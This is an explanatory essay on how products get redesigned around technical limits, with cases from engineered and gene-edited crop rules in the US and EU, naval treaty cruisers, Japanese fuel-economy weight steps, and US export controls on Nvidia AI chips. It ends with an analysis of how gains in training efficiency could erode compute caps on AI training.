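Opponents had also tried to use USDA's power to restrict *noxious weeds*. In 2002, campaign groups asked the agency to list glyphosate-tolerant bluegrass as one, but it refused because it concluded that bluegrass did too little damage to need federal control. The weed regulations were poorly suited to restricting engineered crops anyway, because they apply to whole species or varieties. They therefore treat an engineered plant and its ordinary counterpart identically, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California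 pointed out in its *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). The agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, was left asking Scotts to work with farmers who feared that the grass would spread into their fields.

The bluegrass is a very clear example of a workaround. It was transgenic, had the same trait as the bentgrass, and could spread its pollen and encourage glyphosate use in the same way. It lacked only the plant-pest DNA, which its critics had never been worried about.

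### A mushroom that browns slowly

Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, wanted a white button mushroom that would keep longer. Mushrooms turn brown partly because of an enzyme called polyphenol oxidase, and the white button mushroom has six genes for it. Yang used CRISPR to delete a few nucleotides from one of these genes, which cut the enzyme's activity by about 30 per cent.

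In October 2015 Yang wrote to APHIS, explaining that the mushroom contained no foreign DNA. The agency answered in April 2016 that it had no reason to think the mushroom was a plant pest and would not regulate it. The mushroom was the first CRISPR-edited organism the agency had cleared.

A Canadian company, Okanagan Specialty Fruits, had meanwhile developed apples that resisted browning by suppressing the same kind of enzyme. But it had used *Agrobacterium*, so it had to petition, which it did in 2010. It got its answer in 2015, whereas Yang waited about six months. The two foods don't seem to differ in risk enough to justify the difference in waiting time.

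The mushroom is much more plausibly a substitute than the bluegrass is. Natural mutations often disable genes, and a mushroom that browns slowly doesn't lead anyone to spray more weedkiller. Yet both products passed the same test, which had little to do with harm.

### "Am I Regulated?"

By 2010 other developers were sending similar letters, and APHIS named the procedure for answering them "Am I Regulated?". According to APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026), the process is voluntary and is not a risk assessment. A reply tells the developer only whether the organism meets the legal definition.

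The agency counts 168 replies from fiscal year 2011 through 2020. It sent 5 to 14 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 85 in 2020. A new rule was about to end the process but would keep the exemption for anything already cleared by letter, so developers probably hurried to get letters while they could.

*Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* reports that USDA did not regulate crops in which editing had added or removed a few nucleotides and left no transgenic material. In March 2018 the agriculture secretary confirmed that the department had no plans to regulate plants that traditional breeding could have produced. But edited organisms were not always exempt. By 2017 APHIS had authorised field trials or shipments of organisms made with editing tools more than 350 times, according to *Meeting report of the OECD conference on "Genome Editing"*, and in many of these cases the developers had also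 used *Agrobacterium*.

### A new rule, and a judge who struck it down

APHIS had wanted to replace the plant-pest test since 2004. In 2008 it proposed to use its powers over noxious weeds as well, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the plan in 2015. In January 2017 it proposed exempting plants that traditional breeding could have produced, while checking other engineered plants for weediness. It withdrew that proposal within ten months, citing fears that it would hinder innovation.

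APHIS finally adopted a rule, known as SECURE, in May 2020. *Divergence and convergence in international regulatory policies regarding genome-edited food* explains that the rule exempted a plant if its only change was a cut that the cell had repaired without a template, the substitution of a single pair of nucleotides, or a gene or variant already found in the plant's gene pool. According to APHIS's *Confirmation Letters*, the agency extended the exemption in November 2024 to plants with up to twelve such edits, each in a different gene.

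SECURE also dealt with the bluegrass problem. According to *Lessons for a SECURE Future*, a new kind of transgenic plant needed a review whether or not it contained plant-pest sequences. Once APHIS had cleared a combination of plant, trait and biological mechanism, later plants with that combination were exempt.

Farming and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck the rule down for two main reasons. First, APHIS had argued for years that it needed its power to regulate weeds to catch harmful engineered plants, then dropped the idea of using it without addressing its earlier concerns. Second, it had justified the exemption for edited plants by assuming that the risks of conventional breeding were acceptable, and ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report that called this assumption scientifically unjustified.

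Donato did not find that edited plants were dangerous, and APHIS could still reach the same conclusion if it gave better reasons. He accepted the exemption for familiar transgenic combinations because the agency had explained why it disagreed with the report on that point. The ruling did not affect plants that developers had already introduced under SECURE, including at least 99 that APHIS had exempted.

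The ruling restored the pre-2020 regulations, including the test that had let the bluegrass through. The Center for Food Safety, one of the groups that sued, had campaigned against that grass. Their lawsuit ended an exemption for edited plants but also restored an older gap for transgenic ones.

Developers were soon writing letters to APHIS again. The agency answered 69 in the 2025 fiscal year, taking 28 days on average, compared with 190 days in the past. Developers of crops that meet the plant-pest definition still have to file a petition before they can sell them without restrictions. Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, reports that the agency announced such a petition for an engineered corn on 9 November 2026.

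### Europe closes the route and then reopens it

European developers hoped that edited plants would share the exemption for plants mutated with radiation or chemicals, since editing also works by causing mutations. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups disagreed in a case about herbicide-tolerant crops. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed with them that the exemption did not cover methods of mutation that had appeared, or mostly developed, since 2001. A plant with one deliberately disabled gene therefore needed the same authorisation as a transgenic plant, even though plants with many random mutations from gamma rays were still exempt.

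The decision was difficult to enforce. Laboratories can usually detect a transgene, but they can't tell a small edit from an identical natural mutation. Nobody can trace an undeclared edit in a wheat field the way scientists traced illegal CFC-11 by measuring the air. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026) gives this difficulty as one reason for changing the law.

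In July 2023 the European Commission proposed dividing edited plants into two categories. Category 1 would cover plants that have at most 20 modifications and could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The rules on GMOs would no longer apply to them. All other edited plants would be in category 2 and stay under those rules, with some adjustments.

Parliament and national governments adopted the law on 17 June 2026, after changing the limits considerably. A category 1 plant must now meet these conditions:

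- It has no more than 20 modifications for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so it can have up to 120.
- Any stretch of DNA that is inserted or substituted is at most 20 nucleotides long, unless it comes from the gene pool that conventional breeders can use. Deletions can be of any length.
- Targeted mutations number no more than three in any one protein-coding sequence.
- The edits are not meant to make the plant tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide.

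The last condition was not in the Commission's proposal. Unlike the others, it concerns what the plant is for. According to the regulation, careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds and lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique". That is a sensible reason to regulate the trait, but the new law applies the condition only to edited plants. Breeders can still use chemical mutagens to produce herbicide tolerance and remain exempt.

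The European Commission says the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old ones. The table is a simplified summary of how four kinds of plant are treated. Its second column covers both the original American rules and those in force today.

| How the developer made the plant | US before SECURE and since December 2024 | US under SECURE | EU today | EU from July 2028 |
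|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign gene, with plant-pest DNA | Regulated | Reviewed if the combination is new | Regulated | Regulated |
| Foreign gene, no plant-pest DNA | Usually unregulated | Reviewed if the combination is new | Regulated | Regulated |
| Small edit, no foreign DNA left | Usually unregulated | Exempt | Regulated | Exempt, except for the two excluded traits |
| Radiation or chemicals | Unregulated | Unregulated | Exempt | Exempt |

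England already had its own law, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act of 2023, which covers organisms whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding. The detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025. Developers must notify the government before selling such a plant and need separate clearance for food and animal feed. The Act does not limit the number of edits or exclude herbicide tolerance, and shops do not have to label the food as precision-bred.

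### Is the harm really absent?

Developers and many plant scientists argue that regulators should treat identical plants the same way. They say that if a breeder could have found the same mutation in a field, the edited plant can't be more dangerous than the natural one, so a special rule for it adds a burden without preventing any harm. Supporters in Europe add that the rule does harm by keeping useful crops from farmers. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that the member of the European Parliament who steered the law through said farmers needed these tools to grow hardier crops with less pesticide.

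The twin argument is strong, but it shows only that the two plants are equally risky. Both sides in the American lawsuit quoted the 2002 National Academy report. APHIS cited the report's finding that genetic engineering as such creates no new categories of risk, and the plaintiffs cited its warning against assuming that whatever conventional breeding can produce is acceptable. The two points are compatible, and together they suggest that regulators should check risky new traits however the breeder produced them, which is roughly what Canada does.

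Many critics would still object if the plants were proven safe to eat, partly because they worry about who controls seed. European breeders can normally use a competitor's conventional variety to develop their own, but a patent on an edited trait may let its owner stop them or charge a fee. In the United States, the president of the National Family Farm Coalition, which led the lawsuit against SECURE, warned that the seed market would not be fair to farmers if companies could decide whether to approve their own patented products (quoted in Organic & Non-GMO Insights, *Victory! Federal Court Strikes Down Lax GMO Rules, Halts GE Crop Introductions*, 2024).

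The EU law partly addresses this concern, though companies may still patent category 1 plants. Applicants must disclose the patents they know of, and patent holders can declare that they will license them on fair terms. The Commission must study the effects on breeders and farmers, and propose further rules if it finds serious problems.

Another concern is choice. Seed for category 1 plants must carry a label, and organic farmers may not use it, but food made from the plants needs no GMO label. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried an accusation that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. A shopper who wants to avoid engineered food on principle would see an unlabelled edited tomato as a workaround, even if it is safe.

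It is not clear how many shoppers feel this way. *Recent developments, challenges and opportunities in genome editing for crop science* describes an online survey of more than 1,200 people in the United States and Switzerland about three edited crops, including a blight-resistant potato and gluten-free wheat. About a quarter reacted negatively, and the rest were positive or neutral. But the survey covered crops with obvious benefits, and someone who likes the idea of the potato may still want it labeled.

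### What happened to the rules on transgenic crops

If edited crops gave developers most of what they wanted, they would probably stop fighting the rules on transgenic ones. Europe's 2026 law on gene editing leaves those rules in place, on the grounds that foreign genes may carry specific risks and that nothing indicates a need for change. Seed and biotechnology companies still welcomed the law as a breakthrough, according to Davies (2026) in *EU passes gene editing regulation*.

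However, the European rules had outlasted their strongest opponents before editing offered an alternative. The German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow modified crops in the EU in 2013. Scientists did not report the first CRISPR-edited plants until 2013. European livestock farmers had little reason to campaign against the rules, since they could feed their animals imported transgenic soya, which the EU authorises. Editing may have made a renewed campaign less likely, but it can't explain why the rules lasted through the 1990s and 2000s.

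The American evidence is mixed. The plant-pest rules stayed in force for nine years after the bluegrass decision while developers wrote letters. The letters were especially useful to developers who could not afford a petition. Large biotechnology companies filed 75 per cent of petitions between 1992 and 2020, and public institutions filed only 4 per cent. The long delay in replacing the rules fits the idea that a way around a restriction reduces the pressure to change it, but the 88,000 comments on the 2008 proposal explain the delay at least as well.

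But editing also made the old distinction harder to defend. In 2019 the president ordered agencies to avoid arbitrary distinctions between similar products made with different technologies, and the next year SECURE relaxed the rules for familiar transgenic plants as well as edited ones. APHIS has since proposed that clearing one transgenic plant should also clear later versions of the same product.

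USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) goes further and asks whether the department should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. It says that decades of reviews have found no materially different risks in engineered plants. The Weed Science Society of America's comment, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), urges the department to keep risk-based oversight under the existing regulations, partly to protect trade and public trust.

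The department bases its case mainly on its long experience with transgenic crops, so editing is at most part of the reason the American rules are loosening. The legal distinctions each side chose probably matter too. The American plant-pest test never distinguished edited plants from transgenic ones, so a challenge to the test helps both. The new European law explicitly distinguishes them, which lets governments free edited plants from restrictions while keeping transgenic ones restricted.

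## Why do limits written as technical specifications invite redesign?

Scotts kept its lawn grass outside American regulation by leaving out plant-pest DNA. Designers of warships, cars and computer chips have responded similarly to limits on tonnage, weight and speed.

Governments write such limits because features are easier to measure than harms. An official can weigh a ship, but nobody can measure how much it adds to the risk of war. With a numerical limit, manufacturers also know in advance what is legal. But their designers can then work out how little they have to change to comply, so products cluster just within the limit.

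How much harm gets past a technical limit depends on the feature it restricts. The limit reduces harm somewhat, even when products are designed right up to it, if changing that feature also makes them less dangerous. But designers have a workaround if they can change the feature cheaply and keep everything else.

### Cruisers built to the limit

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, the largest warships. Ships that displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried no gun larger than 8 inches did not count towards that cap, and the treaty did not limit their number.

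Most cruisers built during the First World War had been much smaller, with guns of about 6 inches. Navies now designed cruisers around the treaty's limits on weight and gun size. Britain developed a new 8-inch gun, which could fire a 256-pound shell 28 kilometres, and put eight of them on each of its County-class cruisers. It completed 13 of these ships, two of them for Australia. The first American treaty cruisers, the two ships of the Pensacola class, carried ten 8-inch guns each. Their side armour was only 2.5 to 4 inches thick, partly to save weight, but the finished ships weighed 9,100 tons, so the designers could have made the armour thicker.

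The way the treaty defined weight mattered too. It counted "standard displacement", which leaves out fuel. Fully loaded, a Pensacola displaced about 11,500 tons.

The 1930 London Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches. It also capped the tonnage of cruisers with guns of that size or smaller, but did not limit how many guns each ship could carry. The United States then built the Brooklyn class, with fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons, and Japan built the Mogami class, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. After the treaty expired at the end of 1936, Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones.

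The limits did restrain the size of individual ships. In the 1940s, when they no longer applied, the American navy built heavy cruisers of more than 13,000 tons. But the competition that the 1922 treaty had stopped in battleships continued in cruisers, and every navy could in effect predict its rivals' next cruiser from the treaty's limits.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Car makers in Japan built many cars to weigh just enough to qualify for an easier fuel-economy target. The government has set fuel-economy standards since 1979, with lower targets for heavier cars because they would need much more expensive changes than light ones to reach the same target. But the targets fall in steps. For cars sold from 2001 to 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre just below 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 at 1,520 kilograms. Makers had to meet the targets on average across the cars they sold, so adding a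 few kilograms to one model could make the whole fleet's target easier to reach.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, describe the incentive with a simple model. Let *e* be a car's fuel economy and *a* its weight. The rule requires:

e ≥ σ(a) + κ

Here κ is a constant and σ(a) falls as the car gets heavier. Suppose improving fuel economy by one unit costs the maker λ. If the target falls smoothly, each extra kilogram saves the maker λ × |σ′(a)|, where |σ′(a)| is the steepness of the fall, so the rule works as a subsidy for weight. If the target falls in steps instead, extra weight saves the maker nothing until the car reaches the next step, where it saves a lot at once. If makers respond to the rule, their cars should cluster exactly at the steps.

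To test this, Ito and Sallee used data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, which included 1,100 to 1,700 versions each year. They grouped the cars into 10-kilogram weight bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bands at the steps. The curve estimates how many cars of each weight there would have been if nobody had aimed for a step. They then adjusted the curve so that the number of extra cars at each step equaled the number missing from the weights just below it.

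At 1,520 kilograms there were 285 more cars than the curve predicted, which made the count 3.75 times as high as expected. Overall, makers are estimated to have added weight to about 10 per cent of cars, by 110 kilograms on average. This probably understates the added weight, because the estimate assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

In 2009, the government introduced a new schedule with steps at different weights, and the bunching moved to the new steps. This is the best evidence that the rule caused the bunching.

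A heavier car uses more fuel, which partly defeats the purpose of a fuel-economy standard, and it is more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee used an estimate that an extra 454 kilograms raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points over its lifetime. Valuing a life at $9.3 million, they calculated a loss of about $2,026 for each altered car, or $1 billion a year across a market of 5 million new cars. The total is rough because their data counted versions of cars rather than sales, and the 10 per cent of versions that were altered may not be 10 per cent of the cars on the road.

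*Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) summarises the published version of the research, which found that the weight-based rule would have cost less than a single target for all cars if every maker had to meet that target alone. But the weight-based rule was twice as expensive as a single target if makers that beat the target could sell credits to those that missed it.

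### Slower links between chips

AI developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the arithmetic and exchanges results with the others, so training speed depends on both how fast the chips calculate and how fast they pass data.

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting the most powerful of these chips to China, and said it would refuse most applications. It wanted to slow China's use of AI in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

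- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- It had a processing performance of 4,800 or more.

Processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could avoid the restriction by missing only one of the two conditions, so it slowed the links between chips. Its A100 chip exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. The A800, made for China, exchanged data at 400, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. By early November 2022, a month after the rule, Chinese server makers were offering the A800. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" (Euronews, 2022). Nvidia later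 made the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100.

The government had a good reason to measure link speed, because fast links make these chips so suitable for joining together in data centres and supercomputers (Fortune, 2023). An analyst quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* called the redesigned chip, the A800, a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. But the bureau concluded within a year that chips below its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

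### Slower chips with fast memory

In October 2023 the bureau stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a law firm's summary, notes that it kept the old limit on processing performance and added one on *performance density*, which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip fell into the most restricted group if it had either:

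- a processing performance of at least 4,800, or
- a processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The bureau set the density limit to prevent another workaround, in which buyers would replace each restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip that scored 1,600, a third of the main limit, would still be restricted if its area was less than about 270 square millimetres. The bureau also created a lower tier for somewhat weaker chips, which exporters could sell to China if they notified the bureau first and it did not object within 25 days.

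The new limits covered the A800 and the H800. According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the message to chip makers was not to bother developing powerful chips for the Chinese market, because the rules would catch up. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, making the same threat about any chip redesigned around a particular limit: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

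Nvidia launched another chip for China, the H20, in 2024. This time it reduced processing performance, which the new rule measured, and kept the links fast, since the rule no longer measured them. It also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100.

The resulting chip was poor for training but good for inference. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each piece of an answer, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, reported that the H20 could not match Nvidia's best chips for training but was suitable for running AI software. Whether that makes the H20 a substitute or a workaround depends on which harm the government most wanted to prevent. If it was the training of new frontier models in China, the H20 removed much of it. But the 2023 rule also mentioned the Chinese military's deployment of AI, and a chip that runs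 models well helps with that.

### The limits tighten and loosen

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. This restored a limit on link bandwidth, which the government had dropped eighteen months earlier, and added one on memory bandwidth. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell.

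Raimondo's "very next day" turned out to be about a year for both the A800 and the H20. The restriction on the H20 then lasted about three months. In July the Trump administration signalled that it might allow the sales after all as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025), so Nvidia did not need to redesign anything.

In January 2026 the government went further and stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains that officials would now consider each application separately. Sellers had to show, among other things, that there were enough of the chips for American buyers and that an independent American laboratory had tested them. The H200 is much better for training than the H20, so a company with a licence could buy a stronger chip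 than the one Nvidia had weakened to make it legal.

### Renting chips abroad

The limits on exports to China applied to where a chip went, so a Chinese company could still rent time on a restricted chip in another country through cloud computing. The bureau had noticed this by 2023, when it asked cloud companies how it might regulate the practice. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists third-party computing among the things that remained open to China.

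Guidance in May 2026 clarified that the licence requirement depended on who was buying the chips. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence wherever it operated. But a customer who rents computing power does not buy the chips.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly addressed the renting of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant if the chips providing it have a combined processing performance above 12 million, which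 is equivalent to 2,500 chips at the 2022 limit of 4,800 each.

Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that data centres abroad must also identify the customers who use their chips. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Data-centre owners can redesign as well. An owner with several sites could keep the computing power it rents to Chinese customers below the threshold at each one. The bureau anticipated this, so the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as a single system. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on such rules, suggests that owners with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Using separate sites would seriously hinder training one large model, because the chips must communicate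 constantly, but would matter much less for inference, where different sites can answer different users. The new threshold may therefore restrict training more than inference, as the 2023 limits did.

| Rule | What it measured | What came next | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Link speed and processing performance, both together | A800 and H800 | Slower links |
| October 2023 | Processing performance, alone or with density | H20 | Slower processing, with fast links and memory |
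| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination | H20 again, after the July reversal | Only the policy |
| January 2026 | Eligibility for individual review, with conditions on the sale | Possible licences for the H200 | Only the policy |
| November 2026 | Total processing performance that a data centre provides to certain companies | Too early to know | Possibly the layout of data centres |

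### What the chip controls achieved

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the best-known evidence that the early limits were too weak. It trained its R1 model on H800s, which Nvidia had built with slower links to comply with the rule, and adapted the model to those chips. In Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the head of an AI software company says that DeepSeek achieved "near-frontier" performance by redesigning its model and making training more efficient.

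This was induced innovation that the American government did not want. Efficient methods are useful on any chip, including better ones that a company may be able to buy or rent later. But DeepSeek's engineers had to spend time working around slow links, and with H100s they could presumably have trained a better model, or the same one sooner. A strong model trained on weakened chips shows that the limit failed to stop Chinese companies from training such models, though it may still have hindered them.

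Built In also cites an estimate by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was roughly three to six months behind the United States. Critics of the controls can point out how short that gap is, and supporters can reply that without the controls there might have been no gap. A comparison group like Dugoua's would help settle this, but there is no way to observe how China's AI industry would have developed with free access to chips.

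Demand for overseas computing is indirect evidence that the limits still hamper Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Losing that access would hardly matter if the chips Moonshot could use at home were nearly as good and as plentiful as the restricted ones. The forecast could be wrong, and it concerns the total amount of computing power as well as the quality of each chip, but it suggests that B − b is large for a company that trains frontier models.

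Companies got round both the chip limits and the plant-pest test, but the chip limits were better because a chip with slower links or slower processing is less useful for training large models, the use that worried the government.

### Better rules and their drawbacks

Ito and Sallee's theory suggests basing a limit on a feature that is hard to change, because a rule distorts a product more when makers can adjust the feature easily. Nvidia, for example, could slow the links on an existing chip within months. But regulators often have few features to choose from, and they may not know how easily engineers can change each one until the engineers try.

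Another remedy is to limit several features at once, which works better if exceeding any one limit is enough to restrict a product. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so designers could avoid the rule by staying under either one. In 2023 the bureau made the rule stricter by restricting any chip that met either of two tests, but it also removed the limit on links, and Nvidia took advantage of that in the H20. Separate limits on processing, links and memory would have left less room for redesign.

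Each added limit also risks restricting products that nobody is worried about. In 2023, the bureau had to make an exception for chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, to avoid restricting more and more consumer products as they improved. Companies had already complained about the 2022 rule. One commenter said that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it by accident or give up legal sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed, but simplified some of the calculations.

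Governments can also move the thresholds as products change. If manufacturers expect this, they may decide that a redesign isn't worth the money. The prospect of a new threshold did not stop Nvidia from launching the H20, perhaps because a chip can earn a great deal in the year before officials restrict it. Japan's new weight steps didn't stop car makers from adding weight either, because they could aim for the new steps.

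Officials who move a threshold must also choose between speed and fairness. If they give companies months of warning, buyers can stockpile, which the bureau gave as a reason for not delaying the 2022 rule. If they act at once, a company that obeyed the old rule may have to write off billions of dollars. A government that can tighten a limit quickly can also loosen it just as quickly when it wants something else, as the reversal on the H20 showed.

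A third approach is to restrict a whole class of products instead of listing the features of one. Germany proposed this for BPA and related bisphenols, and the April 2025 requirement did something similar for chips by covering both the H20 and anything that matched it. Regulators then don't have to chase each new version, but somebody still has to decide what belongs to the class. The 2022 chip rule included items "elsewhere" on the export control list that matched the performance of the restricted chips. Exporters objected that they might have to test huge numbers of products to see which qualified. In 2023 the bureau agreed to name nine categories instead, which was clearer but relied on a list again.

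The most direct remedy is to write the purpose or the effect into the rule. The November 2026 rule does this in part, since it depends on who will use the chips and what the supplier knows about them. But the American government turned to technical limits in 2022 partly because rules about purpose were not working well. It said that China's close links between civilian and military research made it hard to tell which products were for military use. A rule that depends on what the supplier knows has the same difficulty, because the supplier may not know. The 2023 exception for chips that companies do not "market" for data centres has a different weakness, since a seller can change its marketing more easily than its chip. The bureau reduced this weakness by denying the exception to any chip that scores 4,800 or more.

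Rules based on effects work best when officials can measure something close to the harm. Ito and Sallee point out that a tax on petrol would be an efficient way to reduce carbon dioxide from cars, because emissions are proportional to the fuel burned. Drivers could reduce their tax only by burning less fuel, and a car maker would gain nothing by adding weight. Nobody can measure the military value of a chip or the danger of an AI model this closely, which is one reason many proposed limits on AI use a compute threshold instead.

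## Can more efficient models get round a cap on AI training?

A compute threshold classifies AI models by how much computation was used to train them, as a proxy for what they can do. Every year, developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. They may therefore eventually work around a cap by training a model that stays under it but matches the models the cap was meant to stop.

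How soon this happens depends on how fast training methods improve and whether the cap itself would slow that improvement. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ by a factor of twenty.

### Where governments put the number

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than a set amount of compute, but a new order replaced it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, passed later in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

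These laws impose duties on developers but don't limit the size of the models they train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses people. The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

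The proposed cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and two well-known open-weight models from 2025 would have exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the cap too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

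Compute has practical advantages over the other things a law could restrict. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three: large training runs need buildings full of chips that use a lot of power, governments can control who gets the chips, and the operations a run uses can be counted. A regulator can also apply a compute limit before a model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute limits to tests of dangerous capabilities because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of.

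Compute is also a better proxy than some features that earlier rules relied on. Scotts could leave plant-pest DNA out of its grass without changing how the grass behaved, but a developer who halves a model's training compute and changes nothing else gets a worse model. Compute becomes a less reliable proxy when developers make other changes that compensate for using less of it.

### How long a cap would hold

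Suppose that a cap allows C operations, and that some worrying capability now takes k times as much training, or kC. If better methods divide the required compute by g every year, then after t years the capability takes kC/g^t. It fits under the cap once that figure has dropped to C:

kC / g^t = C

g^t = k

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the cap is 10^24, k is 100. The table shows how many years it would take for training such a capability to become legal, for this gap and for a smaller and a larger one.

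| Compute needed now, as a multiple of the cap (k) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a much stricter cap adds little time. A cap ten times lower adds about two years if g is 3, but only about seven months if g is 60. Uncertainty about k matters in the same way, so a government that misjudges a dangerous model's compute by a factor of ten will be wrong about the date by seven months to two years.

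The formula treats g as a single number that stays constant, applies equally to large and small training runs, and doesn't respond to the cap. All of these assumptions are doubtful.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. It is based on language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only *pretraining*, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers improve the model further.

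MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. Scher grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average using weights that Scher chose by judgement.

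The individual lines vary widely. The required compute fell about twofold a year at one score and almost 30,000-fold a year at the next lowest. Some lines are based on only two or three models. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that such a wide spread shows the method is unreliable. Shah also thought the method overstated progress, since developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference. But Shah agreed that 3 was too low, and a forecast Shah made for one score implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year, fairly close to Scher's 20.

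Scher and the older research were partly measuring different things. Scher measured *catch-up*, which is how quickly other developers become able to match a capability with less computing power once somebody has shown that it is possible. These developers can copy published methods and learn from the first model's answers. The older research tried to measure how much methods had improved in general, which also affects how fast the most capable models advance.

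Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that new methods also look better when tested on hard targets than on easy ones, because an old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given target falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

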